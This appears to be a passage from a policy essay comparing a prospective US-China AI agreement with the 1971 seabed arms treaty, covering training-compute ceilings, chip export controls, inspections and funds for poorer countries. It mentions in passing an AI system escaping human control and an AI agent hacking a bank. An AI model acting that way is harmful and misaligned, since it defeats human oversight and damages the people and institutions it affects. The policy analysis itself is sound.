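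The two governments also have more in common on safety than on trade. Both would suffer if an AI system escaped human control, but China wants to buy the best American chips and the United States doesn't want it to have them. In a combined negotiation, China could ask for chips in return for accepting common tests, which would give American officials who opposed the sale a reason to oppose the tests. Any other economic dispute could also disrupt the talks, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

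One argument for negotiating limits and benefits together is that a ceiling on AI training would let the leading countries keep the models they have already trained, while a country that had never built one would lose the chance to catch up. That country could reasonably ask for compensation, as countries without nuclear weapons did when they were promised peaceful nuclear technology under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

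Small countries also have safety demands that the large ones may overlook. At Bridgetown, the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, said that small states often have no chance to contribute to the rules that affect them. She wanted AI systems to be sold only on the condition that the buyer could cut them off, and agreed that a developer should pay if its AI agent hacked a bank in Barbados. The United States and China might never think to include such terms for customers in an agreement about their own laboratories.

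A single bargain could give such countries more influence, but it would not guarantee that they received anything. UNCLOS was such a bargain, and its members still have no mining royalties to share. A country could also hold up a safety agreement to get better terms on something else, as happened in the talks on radiological weapons. And if countries received large numbers of chips in return for their consent, the bargain would spread the equipment that the safety agreement was meant to control.

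Negotiators could instead write separate agreements and link them at a few fixed points. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows how this can work even within one treaty. Rich countries had to cut production first, and most developing countries had ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the parties agreed on a fund to help those countries pay for the change. An AI agreement could similarly apply immediately to the countries with the largest data centres, while other countries would have to monitor chips only after a fund had paid for the inspectors and equipment.

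That link would also improve safety. Gill pointed out that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. A warning about a dangerous AI system is of little use to a government with nobody to act on it. Paying for response teams in poorer countries shares a benefit that rich countries already have, without giving anyone the means to train a powerful model.

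Any link between limits on AI and the sharing of its benefits has to include a definite consequence for failing to deliver the benefits. Article V of the seabed treaty set no consequence, and the talks it promised never began. A promise to discuss AI benefits later would probably end the same way. If a country's duties do not start until the money arrives, donors lose something by failing to pay. The drawback is that some countries have no duties in the meantime, so this arrangement is better suited to countries with few chips than to those with large data centres.

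### Testing the seabed comparison

The 1971 ban did not have to restrict mining because negotiators could distinguish weapons installations from mining equipment. A ceiling on AI training would limit beneficial models along with dangerous ones, because the same chips, electricity and engineers can produce a model that finds new drugs or one that helps somebody design a biological weapon, and a single model may be able to do both.

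Other limits on AI are more like the seabed ban. Neither a promise to keep humans involved in military decisions nor a duty to report serious incidents stops a company from training a model or selling it to hospitals. Tests before release fall in between, since they delay products and cost money but still let developers sell a model that passes.

The comparison is also weak because advanced AI is already deployed. Neither superpower had firm plans for seabed weapons, so the treaty cost nobody any income, but companies sell advanced AI around the world and many want to sell more. Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair, told the Bridgetown summit that AI was in some ways moving "faster than the speed of safety" but also needed to spread faster, especially in the Global South.

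The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would reduce this problem by letting people keep using existing AI. Its ban on superintelligence would be preventive, like the seabed treaty, because it would cover systems that nobody has yet. But many AI companies openly intend to build such systems and have invested in doing so. Negotiating benefits separately from safety would not make those companies more willing to stop. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

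The seabed negotiators also had a fixed boundary, and they did not need to reconsider the 12-mile distance when submarines improved. A training threshold, by contrast, becomes weaker as developers find more efficient methods. If training became three times as efficient each year, then after two years a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model that originally needed 9 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice what DeepSeek-R1 took. To restrict capability to the same degree, the parties would have to cut the ceiling from 10^24 to about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

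Each cut to the threshold would reopen the question of who may build what. Scholefield and colleagues report that Miotti and Wasil want countries to review the threshold at least once a year. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest revising such thresholds as often as every couple of months. Negotiators might keep economic disputes out of the original talks but still face them at every review. They could let a technical body change the threshold, but governments would argue over who its members should be.

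Inspection also differs, because ships can observe seabed activities from the water above, while AI data centres are on land, inside national borders, and usually owned by companies. Scher and colleagues think inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips. No party to the seabed treaty had to allow comparable access on its own soil. Brazil objected to foreign ships looking too closely at its continental shelf, so governments are likely to object more strongly to inspectors inside data centres on their territory.

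### A disclaimer for an AI agreement

The clause below adapts the seabed treaty's disclaimer to AI. It is an illustration and does not come from any existing proposal.

> 1. No Party may cite this Agreement, or anything a Party does to comply with it, as supporting or weakening any Party's position on export controls, intellectual property or access to markets.
>
> 2. Paragraph 1 does not excuse any Party from the limits on training or from inspection.

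The words "anything a Party does to comply with it" follow the Antarctic Treaty's rule on activities; the seabed treaty has no such rule. Paragraph 2 states explicitly that the clause exempts nobody from the limits.

Suppose Country A makes advanced chips and restricts their sale, while Country B buys chips and considers the restrictions unlawful. Both join an agreement that forbids training above 10^24 FLOP and requires monitoring of any site with more than 16 H100s, using the figures from Scher and colleagues.

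| Dispute | Can the clause set it aside? |
|---|---|
| A refuses to license a sale of chips to B | Yes. A keeps its restriction and B keeps its objection |
| A company in B trains a small model on books, and publishers in A object | Yes. The ceiling is the same whoever owns the books |
| A's model passes the agreed safety tests, and A demands that B let it be sold there | Yes. Passing the tests gives no right to sell |
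| A laboratory in B wants to train a medical model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP | No. The model is over the ceiling |
| Inspectors in B find chips that A never licensed | Only in part. A cannot cite the agreement in support of its restrictions, but it now knows where the chips are |
| A fears that inspectors will copy an unreleased model | No. A's ownership is safe on paper, but the secret may still leak |

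The clause could also separate two measures of computing power, much as the seabed treaty separated its 12-mile line from the width of the territorial sea. The US chip rule of November 2026 sets a threshold of 12 million TPP for certain access to data centres, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. A country could accept monitoring above a threshold of 16 chips without endorsing the American figure or any American right to decide who uses chips abroad.

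The clause cannot resolve the medical laboratory's dispute. The laboratory's model is illegal under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP but would have been legal under one of 10^25. B may now have to buy a similar model from a company in A that finished training it before the agreement began, so the ceiling helps determine which country earns money from medical AI. A disclaimer can stop A from claiming that B approved of this result, but B still loses the income. To address that loss, negotiators would have to change the ceiling, allow an exception or compensate B, and in each case they would be negotiating about benefits.

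The agreement needs a separate rule for unlicensed chips. Inspectors have to count every chip, or B could use the uncounted ones for forbidden training. But B will be reluctant to let inspectors in if A then punishes the companies that supplied the chips. The agreement could allow inspectors to report how many chips a site has but not where they came from. This would protect B's suppliers but make A's export controls harder to enforce, so A might refuse. The clause does not help here because inspectors must either report where the chips came from or withhold it.

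An agreement cannot stay neutral on a measure it relies on for enforcement. A disclaimer on export controls would also conflict with Scher and colleagues' plan, because their coalition would use such controls to keep chips away from countries that refused to join. A disclaimer on market access would similarly conflict with Macron's idea of admitting only companies that accept the Paris Call.

The clause would also help A more than B. In 1971 the coastal states mostly wanted to preserve their claims, and the disclaimer could do that. But if B joined mainly to secure a supply of chips, it would gain little from a promise to preserve its current position, and a text that left A's export controls untouched would remove its reason to sign.

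### Whose consent would each agreement need?

The seabed treaty depended mainly on the two superpowers, but the number of governments that matter for AI varies with the type of agreement.

| Agreement | Consent it needs | Effect on AI's benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts about serious incidents | The United States and China at first, and cooperation from developers | Almost none |
| Human control of military decisions | Each country whose forces use AI, starting with the most powerful | Little effect on civilian uses |
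| Common tests before release | Countries where developers work, and the developers themselves | Some delay and cost |
| A ceiling on training | The United States and China, then every country that could host or supply large numbers of chips | Decides who may build advanced models |
| A fund for AI capacity | Donors and recipients | Provides benefits directly |

Incident alerts and human control of military decisions are best suited to separate talks, because they barely affect AI production and a few governments can start them. Common tests could also begin separately, but they would be more useful if countries without large developers helped design them, since those countries know which languages and local uses the developers have missed.

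A ceiling on AI training is a poor candidate for complete separation from talks on sharing AI's benefits. The United States and China could start one between themselves, but it would last only if other countries stopped companies from moving large projects to their territory. Malaysia and Brazil, for example, could ask for reliable access to chips in return for monitoring the ones they have. This gives them more influence than most developing countries had over the seabed weapons treaty. Many of the poorest countries host few advanced chips and would have little to withhold, so a bargain that rewards only the countries whose cooperation is needed could leave them with almost nothing.

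Those countries have more to gain from a separate fund. Mining companies wanted secure legal rights before they invested in the deep seabed, so there was no revenue to share while governments argued over the regime. AI companies already earn money, and a few governments, companies or foundations could pay for chips, engineers and incident response teams without waiting for the United States and China to agree. The Bridgetown summit asked for this kind of investment on 23 November. If donors withheld the money until there was a treaty on dangerous AI, poorer countries could lose years of help because of a dispute they have little power to settle.
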